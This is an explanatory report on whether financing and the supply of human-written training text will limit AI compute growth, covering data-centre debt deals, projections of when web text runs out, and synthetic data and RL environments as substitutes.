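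Meta is an example of how the limit works. At the end of October 2026, the rating agency S&P kept Meta's high rating of AA- but changed the outlook from stable to negative. S&P expects Meta's debt to rise from about 0.1 times yearly earnings in 2025 to more than 1.0 times, its threshold for a downgrade, as soon as 2027. Most of the increase comes from leasing data centres. Meta disputes S&P's view. The warning makes further borrowing somewhat more expensive, but a company rated one step below AA- can still borrow easily.

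OpenAI and Anthropic had no public credit rating when Van Nieuwerburgh wrote his first draft in March 2026. They benefited from this source mainly by renting capacity from companies that have one.

### Private credit and borrowing off the balance sheet

Private credit is lending by investment funds that negotiate directly with the borrower and usually keep the loan until it is repaid. For data centres, the borrower is often a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to own one project. It buys or builds the data centre, leases it to a technology company, and repays its lenders from the rent.

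Van Nieuwerburgh uses Meta's Hyperion data centre as his main example. Meta sold 80% of the project to the investment firm Blue Owl, and their joint venture borrowed $27 billion for a project worth about $30 billion. The joint venture's debt is 90% of the project's value, while Meta's own debt was 25% of its book value. Meta is the only tenant. It can leave every four years from 2029, but must pay the difference if the site sells for less than a guaranteed minimum. The lenders receive 6.58% interest, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on its own bonds. In return, Meta keeps the debt off its balance sheet, although it still bears much of the risk.

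Such arrangements are now common. Van Nieuwerburgh cites an estimate by the rating agency Moody's that the large cloud companies have $970 billion in lease commitments, $660 billion of which is not on their balance sheets. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, a BIS article from March 2026, calls this "shadow borrowing" and notes that banks also lend to the vehicles. A forecaster who looks only at reported debt will overestimate how much more the companies can borrow.

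This source depends on the tenant's ability to pay rent, any guarantee from a stronger company, and what the chips or buildings would fetch if the tenant left. The best figure to watch is the interest rate on unguaranteed debt. Aldasoro and colleagues found that AI-related companies paid 6.2 percentage points over the benchmark rate on private credit loans, while other borrowers paid 6.1. If lenders consider AI companies ordinary risks while shareholders expect exceptionally high profits, one group may well be wrong.

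Nobody knows how much more these funds will lend. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that outstanding private credit to AI-related companies is just over $200 billion and project that it will reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030. Van Nieuwerburgh reports a projection by the bank Morgan Stanley that private credit will provide about $800 billion for data centres between 2025 and 2028. These projections measure slightly different things, but a forecaster who uses one should know about the other.

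### Commitments and actual spending

News reports often put contracts, plans and payments into a single total. Anthropic's filings make it possible to separate them:

| Anthropic's compute | Amount |
|---|---|
| Signed commitments, almost all for compute | $895 billion |
| Part of these due within 12 months | $70 billion |
| Planned purchases from Google and AMD without fixed amounts | $145 billion to $170 billion or more |
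| Compute and infrastructure expenses, first nine months of 2026 | $18.8 billion |

The largest figure is almost 48 times the smallest. An estimate of how much compute Anthropic could use this year should start with its expenses. The signed contracts are better evidence about the next few years, since suppliers are likely to build what a customer has promised to pay for. Planned purchases without fixed amounts deserve less weight. Even a signed total can include optional or conditional parts, and the reported figure for SpaceX's AI business is "up to" $120.5 billion.

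Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* put OpenAI's commitments at $1.4 trillion in December 2025. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, less than 4% of that total.

Anthropic is also counting on revenue it has not yet earned to meet its commitments. It can easily pay the $70 billion due within a year, because it had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the flotation raised about $105 billion more. Its ability to pay the rest depends on how much its revenue grows.

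### Is money already the limit?

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that financing will not be a bottleneck, at least in the near term. It examines how Anthropic financed a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. When the plan was announced in November 2025, Anthropic's annualised revenue was below $9 billion. By August 2026, Epoch AI could trace nearly $50 billion of debt for the project, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

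About $15.2 billion of this pays for five data centres, and Google has promised to cover part of the losses if the company renting them stops paying. The other $34.5 billion pays for Google's AI chips. A special purpose vehicle buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The chip designer Broadcom, which profits from the sale, backs most of the debt:

| Part of the loan | Amount | Interest rate | Backed by Broadcom |
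|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

Lenders were thus willing to risk $4.5 billion on Anthropic and its chips without a guarantee. They charged 2.75 percentage points more interest than on A2, partly because the vehicle repays B last. Anthropic could have afforded that rate on more of the debt. Paying it on the $24 billion of A2 would have added $660 million a year in interest, less than 1% of the company's annualised revenue in October. But investors might not have lent the whole sum without Broadcom's support.

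The guarantees may also be hard to repeat on a larger scale. Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2028, and the first deal covered a little over one. If later deals were structured the same way, they would need almost $700 billion of debt, and Broadcom would have to back about $600 billion of it. Epoch AI expects later deals to become larger and cheaper if the first ones go as planned, because more lenders should then be comfortable with this kind of loan. That is plausible, but by the end of 2028 lenders will have seen at most about half of the payments on the first five-year lease.

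Market conditions worsened soon after the study appeared. In late October, OpenAI cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion, and its expected valuation fell from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, according to Ma. The $10 billion cut equals a fifth of OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026. Alphabet's shares fell about 12%, their largest one-day drop ever, after the company reported its spending and cash flow. When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, the Nasdaq was down more than 11% from early October.

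Smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, often called neoclouds, were in more trouble. Their shares and bonds fell sharply in October because investors feared they had borrowed too much. IBTimes UK's *US Economy 'Would Be in a Recession' Without AI Data Centres* reports that in late July, insuring the debt of CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, already cost about 8.55% of the insured amount per year, which implies roughly a 50% chance of default within five years. The real chance is probably lower, since insurers also charge for taking the risk. Lenders may not offer a company in this position a loan at any rate it could afford.

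However, the same markets still supplied large sums to stronger companies. In the week when OpenAI cut its target, SpaceX closed $40 billion in debt financing, Microsoft sold $25 billion in bonds, and Meta announced plans to raise $95 billion in equity. Anthropic then sold more shares than it had planned, at $83 each, above its target range of $70 to $78. The shares closed 17% higher on the first day.

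Anthropic's prospectus supports both sides. Investors gave the company more than $100 billion in a falling market, but they knew it had promised to spend nearly seven times its cash. If its revenue stops growing, those commitments will make it a riskier borrower than a company with the same sales and fewer commitments.

The $5 billion of short-term capacity may be the most informative detail. Like the rise in chip rents earlier in the year, it suggests a shortage of chips or data centres, so money was probably not what limited Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's smaller funding round is harder to interpret, because investors may have preferred a rival whose accounts they could read. The evidence for a funding limit is strongest for neoclouds, and that limit would matter for frontier developers if they lost suppliers as a result.

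### Why spending would probably slow gradually

If investors became much more cautious, the effect on computing capacity would take time to appear. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so much of what it will use in 2027 is already under contract. Hyperion's lenders provided money in October 2025 for a site that should open in 2029.

Lenders also pay in stages. In the deal for Google's chips, they release the money in about 16 instalments over a little more than a year, as the equipment arrives. This keeps the debt roughly in line with the value of the chips that lenders could seize. If deliveries are late, the spending is delayed too.

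Long lead times also make each new expansion harder to finance. Suppose a developer's need for compute triples every year. If it can rent capacity one year ahead, it has to order three times what it uses now. If the project is large enough to take two years to build, it has to order nine times its current use. Today's revenue must then convince lenders that the developer will need nine times as much compute. Some will wait for another year of results, or lend for only part of the project. Growth can therefore slow well before developers reach the limit of what they could in principle borrow.

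S&P's forecast for Meta follows this pattern. It expects capital expenditure of $140 billion in 2026, more than $225 billion in 2027 (growth of at least 61%) and $252 billion in 2028 (growth of at most 12%), with little change after that. A Wells Fargo analyst quoted in Mint says most investors now expect AI spending across the industry to slow meaningfully in 2028. Others in the same report think shortages of chips, power equipment and construction workers will also slow spending, so a slowdown in 2028 would not by itself prove that money had run out.

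Funding could still stop suddenly. Chip suppliers, cloud companies and developers increasingly depend on each other's contracts and guarantees, and a default by one of them could make lenders withdraw from the rest. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that earlier booms in railways and telecommunications often ended in financial stress when demand fell short of expectations. He expects the AI boom to be larger than either. CNA's *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says* reports his latest estimate that it will take 3.6% of US output a year through 2032, compared with 2.2% for the railways. Aldasoro and colleagues measured investment in mid-2025, when it was about 1% of output, and thought the boom was not especially large by historical standards.

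### How much revenue a compute bill requires

To see what all this means for a single developer, suppose it has a yearly bill for all its compute, including what it uses to serve customers. Revenue and outside investors have to cover the bill between them:

**revenue needed = (compute bill − outside funding) / share of revenue available for compute**

The share available for compute is what remains after staff, marketing and all other costs. Anthropic spent 57% of its revenue on compute in the first nine months of 2026 while its operations roughly broke even, so 55% is a reasonable starting point. For a bill of $100 billion a year, the formula gives these results:

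| Share of revenue available for compute | No outside funding | $25 billion a year | $50 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $250 billion | $188 billion | $125 billion |
| 55% | $182 billion | $136 billion | $91 billion |
| 70% | $143 billion | $107 billion | $71 billion |

At 55%, every $1 billion of outside money replaces about $1.8 billion of revenue, but borrowed money has to be repaid. Suppose the developer borrows $25 billion every year at 8.5%, the rate on the unguaranteed part of Anthropic's loan, and repays each loan in five equal yearly payments of about $6.3 billion. By the fifth year, the payments on the first four loans come to $25.4 billion, slightly more than the new loan brings in. Borrowing a constant amount therefore helps for only four years. After that, the developer must borrow more each year, sell shares, or pay the whole bill from revenue.

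We can apply the same formula to Anthropic's commitments. After the $70 billion due in the first year, $825 billion remains. If we assume Anthropic pays this evenly over six years, it would owe $137.5 billion a year. Paying that without outside funding would require annual revenue of $250 billion, about three times its annualised revenue in October 2026. Anthropic would reach that level in about 20 months if its revenue doubled every year, but would need more than three years at 40% annual growth.

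Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that AI companies together would need about $3.7 trillion in yearly revenue by 2032 to earn the return investors expect. He started from OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue of about $100 billion, which would have to grow about 80% a year. With the October figures of $50 billion and $81 billion, the required growth falls to about 75% a year for six years, and it would be lower if other companies earned part of the total.

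It is unclear where $3.7 trillion in revenue would come from. Kshirsagar cites scenarios in which AI adds $540 billion, $2.8 trillion or $10.9 trillion to American output in 2030, so the required revenue exceeds the entire gain in the middle scenario. Unless the gain is closer to the highest figure, AI companies would need many customers abroad, or a share of the roughly $16 trillion a year that the United States now spends on labour.

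## Measuring the stock of human text and projecting when it runs out

Money can buy more chips and data centres but little new writing. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) imagine hiring 10 million people to type 40 words a minute for eight hours a day. A year of wages would come to hundreds of billions of dollars, and the workers would produce about 70 trillion words, or 88 trillion tokens. That is less than three times as much text as DeepSeek used to pre-train a single model in 2026.

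Developers therefore rely mostly on text that people have already written for other purposes. Anyone can train on this text again, so when forecasters say it will "run out", they mean that the largest training sets will have grown to include all of it. After that, training sets can grow only as fast as people write more.

### Counting the text on the web

In the 2024 revision of their study, Villalobos and colleagues start from the number of pages in Google's search index. To estimate it, they picked 100 words, from common to rare, and measured the share of pages in a large web sample that contained each one. They then looked up how many results Google reported for each word. If 1% of the sampled pages contain a word and Google reports 2.5 billion results for it, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. Their median estimate was also about 250 billion, with a 95% interval of 100 billion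 to 1.2 trillion.

The count depends on Google figures that are not very reliable. Google reports about twice as many results for automated queries as on its website, and the study used the higher numbers.

At roughly 2,000 tokens per page, 250 billion pages contain about 510 trillion tokens. Much of this is spam, boilerplate or other poor text, so Villalobos and colleagues assume developers would keep 10% to 40% of it. They then multiply by three to five, because a model can learn from the same text more than once. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the revised study, gives a result of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

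Any of the following figures could pass for "the stock of text", so it is worth checking which one a forecast uses:

| What the figure includes | Tokens |
|---|---|
| All text in Google's index | 510 trillion |
| The same, without low-quality text | 50 to 200 trillion |
| The same, counting repeated use | about 300 trillion |
| A high estimate for the index, plus private platforms and messages, unfiltered | 3,000 trillion |

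Villalobos and colleagues projected demand for text by combining two projections with equal weight. One assumed training sets would keep growing about 2.4-fold a year. The other used a forecast of training compute to calculate how many tokens each run would need at 20 tokens per parameter. In the combined projection, the median year when demand reaches the stock of text is 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. By then, the largest run would use about 400 trillion tokens and 5 × 10^28 FLOP.

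### What changed between 2022 and 2024

The first version of the study, from 2022, gave a much earlier date. It counted high-quality text separately and estimated that there were about 9 trillion words of it (90% interval 4.6 trillion to 17 trillion), or about 11 trillion tokens. It concluded that training sets would almost surely exhaust this stock before 2027, with a median date in mid-2024. It projected that lower-quality text would run out between 2030 and 2050.

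Villalobos and colleagues based the 9 trillion figure on the datasets developers were using at the time. About half of a typical high-quality dataset came from the web, and the rest was mostly books, scientific papers, news and code. They estimated how much text exists in digitised books, papers and public code, and assumed that these would make up 30% to 50% of the largest dataset anyone could build. Because of this assumption, the scarcity of books and papers also limited how much web text they counted.

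According to Epoch AI, two findings led to the revision. Carefully filtered web pages trained models better than curated collections did, which raised the estimate fivefold. Experiments also showed that developers can repeat text several times with little loss, which raised it another two- to fivefold. The estimated stock therefore grew roughly 30-fold, although no one had found new text.

As the 2022 forecast roughly predicted, training sets outgrew its estimate of all high-quality text. The largest known sets had reached about 15 trillion tokens by 2024, according to Epoch AI's study of limits to 2030. But no shortage stopped developers, because the forecast had defined usable text too narrowly. The 2024 forecast could fail in the same way if developers learn to use text that they now throw away.

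The projected date could also be too early because demand may be growing more slowly than 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, demand would rise from 15 trillion tokens in 2024 to about 86 trillion in 2026. DeepSeek used 33 trillion in 2026, which implies growth of only about 1.5-fold a year if its model is typical. It may not be, since other developers may have used far more text without publishing the amount.

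Later publications have mostly kept to similar dates. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, puts the recent growth of training sets at 2.7-fold a year and suggests that human text might run out by 2030. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, write that internet data is growing too slowly to support the current rate of progress past 2028. They cite earlier work rather than making a new count, so their paper adds little independent support for the date.

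### How much repeated text is worth

The best evidence on repeating training text comes from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters on parts of C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. They either fixed the amount of unique text and varied the model's size and the number of passes over that text, or fixed the compute and varied how much of the text was unique.

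In their largest comparison, Muennighoff and colleagues trained two copies of a model with 8.7 billion parameters, one on 178 billion different tokens once and the other on 44 billion tokens four times. The second copy's final loss was only 0.5% higher. They also tested a smaller model on 19 language tasks, and its scores did not drop significantly until it had trained on the same text more than about four times.

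They then changed the scaling law to include repetition. Suppose a developer has U unique tokens and repeats them R times after the first pass. The run is then worth as much as a single pass over this many fresh tokens:

**effective tokens = U × [1 + R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))]**

R\* sets how quickly repeated text loses its value, and their experiments put it at about 15. Here is what the formula gives, along with the time that repetition would gain if the need for text doubled every year:

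| Passes | Equivalent amount of fresh text | Years gained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 × U | 0 |
| 2 | 2.0 × U | 1.0 |
| 4 | 3.7 × U | 1.9 |
| 8 | 6.6 × U | 2.7 |
| 16 | 10.5 × U | 3.4 |
| Unlimited | 16 × U | 4.0 |

Four passes over the same text are worth 93% as much as one pass over four times as much text. Sixteen passes waste about a third of the compute, and further repetition adds little.

These results may not hold for frontier models, because DeepSeek's training set was about 185 times as large as the biggest one in these experiments. The formula is also too optimistic about extreme repetition. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained models for 44 passes, the loss began to rise partway through, which the formula cannot represent. They also repeated the whole dataset every time, whereas a developer might repeat only a few sources. That may make its model worse if the sources are repeated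 very often. In an earlier experiment they cite, repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times made a model significantly worse.

Muennighoff and colleagues also tried filling the gap with code, and found they could replace up to half of the text with Python without lowering the average score on language tasks. They suggest that doubling the data with code and then training on all of it four times should be about as good as having eight times as much unique data. But frontier developers can't count on the full gain, because their training sets already contain a lot of code.

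### Calculating a date

Suppose the largest run now uses 30 trillion tokens, close to DeepSeek's figure. If compute grows fourfold a year and the need for data grows with the square root of compute, demand for data doubles every year. It reaches 300 trillion tokens after ln(10) / ln(2) years, or about 3.3 years, which is late 2029 or early 2030 counting from 2026.

The 300 trillion tokens already include repetition, so making four passes over the text does not add a further two years. If we assume four passes, 300 trillion tokens correspond to 75 trillion unique tokens. Demand would reach 75 trillion after 1.3 years, and repetition would provide the other two years.

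The result depends a lot on the inputs. This table shows how many years it takes to get from 30 trillion tokens to the low, central and high estimates of the stock:

| Yearly growth in demand | 100 trillion | 300 trillion | 1,000 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 3.0 | 5.7 | 8.6 |
| 2.0-fold | 1.7 | 3.3 | 5.1 |
| 2.4-fold | 1.4 | 2.6 | 4.0 |

If demand for text doubles annually, a tenfold difference in the stock moves the date it runs out by 3.3 years. Slower growth in compute can matter nearly as much. If a lack of funding reduced that growth from fourfold to 2.5-fold a year, demand for text would grow about 1.6-fold a year instead of doubling, and 300 trillion tokens would last about five years.

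New writing has less effect on the projected date. Epoch AI projects that the text on the indexed web will grow by 50% between 2024 and 2030, or about 7% a year. Including this growth delays the date in the central case by only about four months. Even that growth estimate may be too high. Villalobos and colleagues found that Google's index had fluctuated over the previous decade without clearly growing, perhaps because old pages disappear about as fast as new ones arrive, or because Google limits how many it keeps.

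Larger models could still improve performance somewhat after training sets stopped growing. Epoch AI calculates that, with data fixed at 300 trillion tokens, performance would eventually level off at what compute-optimal training could reach with about 100 times the compute and enough text. Approaching that level with fixed data would take far more than 100 times the compute.

### Smaller models need more text

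Overtraining means training a small model for longer than is compute-optimal. With the same compute, using five times the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter requires 2.2 times as much text, and using 100 times that number requires ten times as much.

If demand doubles every year, overtraining by a factor of five brings forward the date the stock runs out by 1.2 years, and overtraining by a factor of 100 does so by 3.3 years. Epoch AI's projections show about the same shift, from 2028 to 2027 for a factor of five and to 2025 for a factor of 100. The 2025 date always looked unlikely for frontier models because, as Villalobos and colleagues note, cost tends to make developers overtrain their largest models less. Meta overtrained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 by a factor of about 10, and the 8-billion-parameter version by a factor of nearly 100.

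The ratio of tokens to parameters also determines how large a training run the available text can support. At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens are enough for a run of 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP. At DeepSeek's ratio of about 670 tokens per active parameter, the same text would support only 8 × 10^26 FLOP, about 83 times what DeepSeek used in 2026. DeepSeek's ratio may be higher partly because of the model's design, since the best ratio for a mixture-of-experts model need not be 20.

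Overtraining is also easy to count twice. A forecast that starts with the number of tokens in an actual training run already includes the developer's overtraining, so only a further increase in the ratio of tokens to parameters would bring forward the projected date when the text runs out.

### Crawler restrictions and copyright

Developers collect web text with crawlers, programs that visit pages and copy them. Site owners can ask crawlers to stay away, forbid copying in their terms of use, or use technical measures to block them. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) describes a rapid decline in the openly available data that AI developers depend on, as more owners impose such restrictions.

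If demand doubles every year, exhaustion comes less than two months sooner when owners withdraw 10% of the stock, and one year sooner when they withdraw half. This assumes the withdrawn text is of average quality. If the best-edited sites close first, models could suffer well before the total runs short. New restrictions also affect developers unequally, because a company that copied a site years ago may still have the text, while a newcomer has to ask for it.

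Copyright could restrict supply in a similar way. When Epoch AI examined this in 2024, US law had not settled whether training on published text counts as "fair use", which requires no permission. Epoch AI expected copyright to have little effect on the total amount of text available, even if rights holders won. Individual writers hold the rights to much of the web, and few could prove that a developer used their work or afford a long lawsuit.

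Large publishers can sue AI developers, but they can also sell them licences. By 2024, OpenAI had agreements with Stack Overflow, The Atlantic, TIME, Vox Media and others. The study suggested that copyright would mainly affect books and reputable news, which are a small part of the web but may be especially useful for training. A forecaster should therefore treat licensing partly as a question of money, because if courts require permission, the text will still be available to developers who can afford the licences.

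That argument is weaker for the many small authors who together wrote most of the web. A developer can negotiate with a few hundred publishers but not, realistically, with millions of bloggers. A strict rule covering all these small authors could remove a large share of the stock, and the 2024 study relies on such a rule being hard to enforce.

### Private text, images and video

Far more text exists than search engines can find. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook contain on the order of 1,000 trillion tokens, and messaging services about the same amount. Adding a high estimate for the indexed web brings the total to 3,000 trillion, which they think would delay exhaustion by about a year and a half.

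The figure for platforms is very rough. Facebook has about 3 billion users, who on average write one post and five comments a month, so it should have accumulated about 100 trillion tokens over ten years. Villalobos and colleagues divide this by Facebook's share of web traffic, 3.6%, to get about 3,000 trillion for all platforms. The same calculation gives 580 trillion using Instagram and 140 trillion using Reddit. The estimate for messages also contains a small error, because it converts an average message of 5.66 words into 4.5 tokens, while the study's own ratio of 0.8 words per token gives about 7.

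Developers probably cannot use most of this text. Training on private messages would seriously violate people's privacy and invite lawsuits. The text is also probably lower in quality than ordinary web pages, and it belongs to competing companies, so no single developer could combine it all.

Images and video are easier to obtain, but their value for training is harder to measure. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated that the internet holds about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. If each image or second of video is worth about 22 tokens of text, as Epoch assumes, the total is roughly 400 trillion tokens. With audio included, Epoch considers it plausible that these sources would triple the data available for training.

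If demand doubles every year, tripling the stock would delay exhaustion by about 1.6 years. This is why Villalobos and colleagues could conclude from similar numbers that images and video would not prevent a bottleneck. The 22-token figure is also little more than a guess. Chameleon-34B, a model the study mentions, represents each image with 1,024 tokens, but that only shows how the model divides up an image, and much of the information may be redundant. Developers would need to know how much an image helps a model with tasks that don't involve images, and the study found little research on this.

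Combining all these sources, the study estimated that 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion usable tokens would be available by 2030. The top of the range requires several favourable assumptions to hold together, including 100 tokens per image and ten passes over the data. It also counts ten passes as ten times the data, but under Muennighoff and colleagues' formula they are worth only about 7.8 times as much as one pass.

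## Testing what can replace scarce human text

A developer that runs out of new human text can look for other ways to improve its models, but which of them help depends on what is missing. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay by the researcher Tom Davidson, distinguishes three kinds of data shortage:

| Shortage | What the developer lacks | Example |
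|---|---|---|
| Quantity | More data of a kind it already has | More encyclopedia articles |
| Quality | Data that shows the same skills at a higher level | Experts' step-by-step solutions to hard maths problems |
| Coverage | Data on skills missing from its training set | Recordings of someone building a financial model, when the training set contains only finished ones |

Forecasts of when text will run out deal almost entirely with quantity. A developer could have plenty of text left and still struggle to train a model for work that people rarely write down. Davidson thinks limits on quantity and quality already reduce the gains from larger pre-training runs somewhat. Automating AI research may also require data that covers more of the work, because records of good research judgement are rare even though public code is abundant.

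### Synthetic text

Synthetic text mainly helps when the amount of human text is too small. The usual method is to have a language model rewrite a human-written document in another form, such as a tutorial or a list of questions and answers. The new version presents the same material in different words, so a model can still learn from it after the original has stopped helping.

However, training on a model's output can make the next model worse. Rare facts and phrasings tend to drop out of what models write, so each generation of models sees fewer of them. Researchers call this decline model collapse. Suppose a fact appears in one of every million documents, and a model that has learned this frequency exactly writes a million new ones. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact, and in that case a model trained only on those documents cannot recover it.

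In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) tested this on OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million parameters. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles, then split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and used the model to generate a continuation of each, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset, used it to generate another, and repeated the process.

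The experiment measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between at each token, so lower is better. OPT-125m scored 115 before training on the real articles and 34 afterwards. Later generations trained only on artificial text and lost "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which presumably means their scores rose by that much above 34. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, performance fell only slightly.

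Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that developers add synthetic text to their old data instead of throwing the old data away. They trained small language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories with 470 million tokens. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size for its successors. This is the loss for two of the models:

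| Model and training data | 9 million parameters | 126 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| First model, original stories | 1.82 | 1.71 |
| Fourth model, only the latest synthetic stories | 2.39 | 2.23 |
| Fourth model, only synthetic stories, but four times as many | 2.18 | – |
| Fourth model, original stories and all synthetic ones | 1.74 | 1.59 |

More synthetic text reduced the damage, but only keeping the original stories prevented it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain this with a simple mathematical model in which each generation fits a straight line to data from the previous one. If new data replace old data, the squared error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If data accumulate, the nth dataset is only 1/n of the total, so its random errors add only 1/n² of the first generation's squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64, so the squared error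 stays below about 1.64 times that of the first generation.

The experiment has two weaknesses. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "original" stories, so the results show that keeping the first dataset helps even when humans did not write it. The models with accumulated data also trained for more steps, so their lower loss does not prove that they learned anything new from the synthetic stories. Still, developers can keep their old copies of the web, so severe collapse is unlikely to limit them.

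Meta trained more than 1,000 models to test how much synthetic text helps (*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, 2025). At larger data budgets, models trained on one third rephrased web text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary web text alone. Training only on rephrased text was no faster than training on ordinary web text. Models trained on mixtures that included textbook-style text, which a model wrote from scratch, showed signs of model collapse.

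Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, also counted the cost of writing the synthetic text:

**total compute = 6 × parameters × tokens + 4 × rewriter's parameters × rewritten tokens**

Rewriting text takes about four operations per parameter for each token, two to read the original and two to write the new version. If the rewriter is as large as the new model and a third of the training tokens are rewrites, rewriting adds 22% to the training compute.

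In Roberts and colleagues' first experiment, human text was plentiful, and a model with 1.7 billion parameters rewrote some of it. From small training runs, they predicted that a run of 10^22 FLOP would do best with 32% rewrites. They then trained four models of 22 billion parameters with different shares of rewrites. The one with 32% did best, with a loss of 0.983 bits per byte of text, compared with 1.061 for the model trained only on human text. It also predicted text better than its rewriter on 10 of 16 sources, with a tenth of the rewriter's training compute. An earlier study had projected that paraphrases would stop helping above 7 billion parameters.

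A developer can therefore use a weaker model to help train a stronger one. But about a third of the average improvement came from one source, a collection of code in 100 programming languages. On Wikipedia text, the improvement was only about 1%. The rewriter had learned from a lot of code, while the human text consisted of educational web pages, so the rewriter filled a gap in coverage with knowledge from its own training. A frontier developer that already trains on everything it can find would gain less from this.

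A second experiment came closer to a frontier developer's situation. Roberts and colleagues had only 5 billion tokens of human text, and each rewriter was the same size as the new model and had trained on the same text. A stronger model supplied just 7 million tokens of examples to teach the rewriters. Models trained on human text alone began to get worse after repeating it more than about three times. Adding rewrites lowered the loss at every size tested, up to 3 billion parameters. For the largest model, the best share of rewrites rose from 13% to 71% as the compute budget grew eightfold.

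Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, expressed the gain in tokens. They gave each model a tenth of the compute-optimal amount of human text, then estimated how much fresh text would have produced the same test scores:

| Parameters | Human text available | Worth of repeating it | Worth with their rewriting method | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
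| 400 million | 0.8 billion tokens | 6.6 billion | 34.1 billion | 5.2× |
| 1.1 billion | 2.2 billion | 15.5 billion | 57.4 billion | 3.7× |
| 2 billion | 4 billion | 21.8 billion | 73.9 billion | 3.4× |

If demand for text doubles every year, a 3.4-fold advantage over repetition delays the effect of a shortage by about 1.8 years. But the advantage shrinks as models get larger across these three sizes, and frontier models are hundreds of times larger still.

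The method also requires training the rewriters, not just prompting them. Yu and Xiong used reinforcement learning to train them to write well, stay faithful to the source and produce text the new model could still learn from. This training raised the share of question-and-answer texts that were faithful to their sources from 35% to 96%. Without the reward for faithfulness, the advantage for the smallest model fell from 5.2 to 2.1.

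The largest model's result seems too good, because it trained on 69.9 billion tokens and performed as if it had trained on 73.9 billion fresh ones. The tests may explain part of this, because all nine consist of questions and the rewriters turned many documents into questions and answers. On HellaSwag, where a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a passage, the model trained on fresh text still did better, with 56% against 54%.

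### RL environments

An RL environment is a simulated task for reinforcement learning. For example, the task might be to rebuild an existing program, with automatic tests that check whether the copy behaves like the original. The model makes many attempts, and training reinforces the ones that score well.

This mainly eases a shortage of high-quality text. Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, so developers can pick out a model's best attempts, which can be better than anything people have written down. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, reached superhuman strength at chess within hours by playing against itself. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers may overcome a shortage of high-quality data "relatively smoothly" by training on what models do in simulations and in the real world, but it equally allows that current methods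 may reach their limits by the end of the decade.

Environments take compute to run and expert time to build. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds environments for several frontier developers. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, he describes one that trains models to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material a model reads. Only specialists in attacking AI systems can design good tasks for it, and few of them are available. He warns that a company that tries to work too quickly will "just produce slop".

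The total cost depends on how well training transfers to other tasks. If skills transfer widely, a few hundred varied environments might be enough. If they don't, developers need separate environments for almost every kind of work and will run short of people to build them.

The research so far is mixed. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a study of RL environments, describes strong transfer among mathematics, programming and science, and attributes it to the large amount of pre-training text on these subjects. It also notes that training on harder problems can lower accuracy on similar but easier ones. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports worse transfer between less similar tasks. In its preliminary experiments, models did better in the environments they trained in but worse in unseen ones.

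*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues that developers usually train agents in a few fixed environments, and that performance often collapses when the rules change. It argues that new environments with different rules might fix this, but more tasks under the same rules would not. Frontier developers may already train on far more varied tasks than academics do, so their agents may transfer better. Even in academic work, it is still unclear how well agents transfer, because most studies test them on tasks similar to their training, as *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) points out.

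### Paid expert demonstrations

An expert demonstration records how a skilled person does a task, including steps that aren't visible in the finished product, so that a model can learn by imitating them. Such demonstrations are the most direct remedy for a shortage of coverage. According to Forethought, OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to demonstrate building financial models, and data suppliers such as Scale AI have moved from casual online workers to qualified experts.

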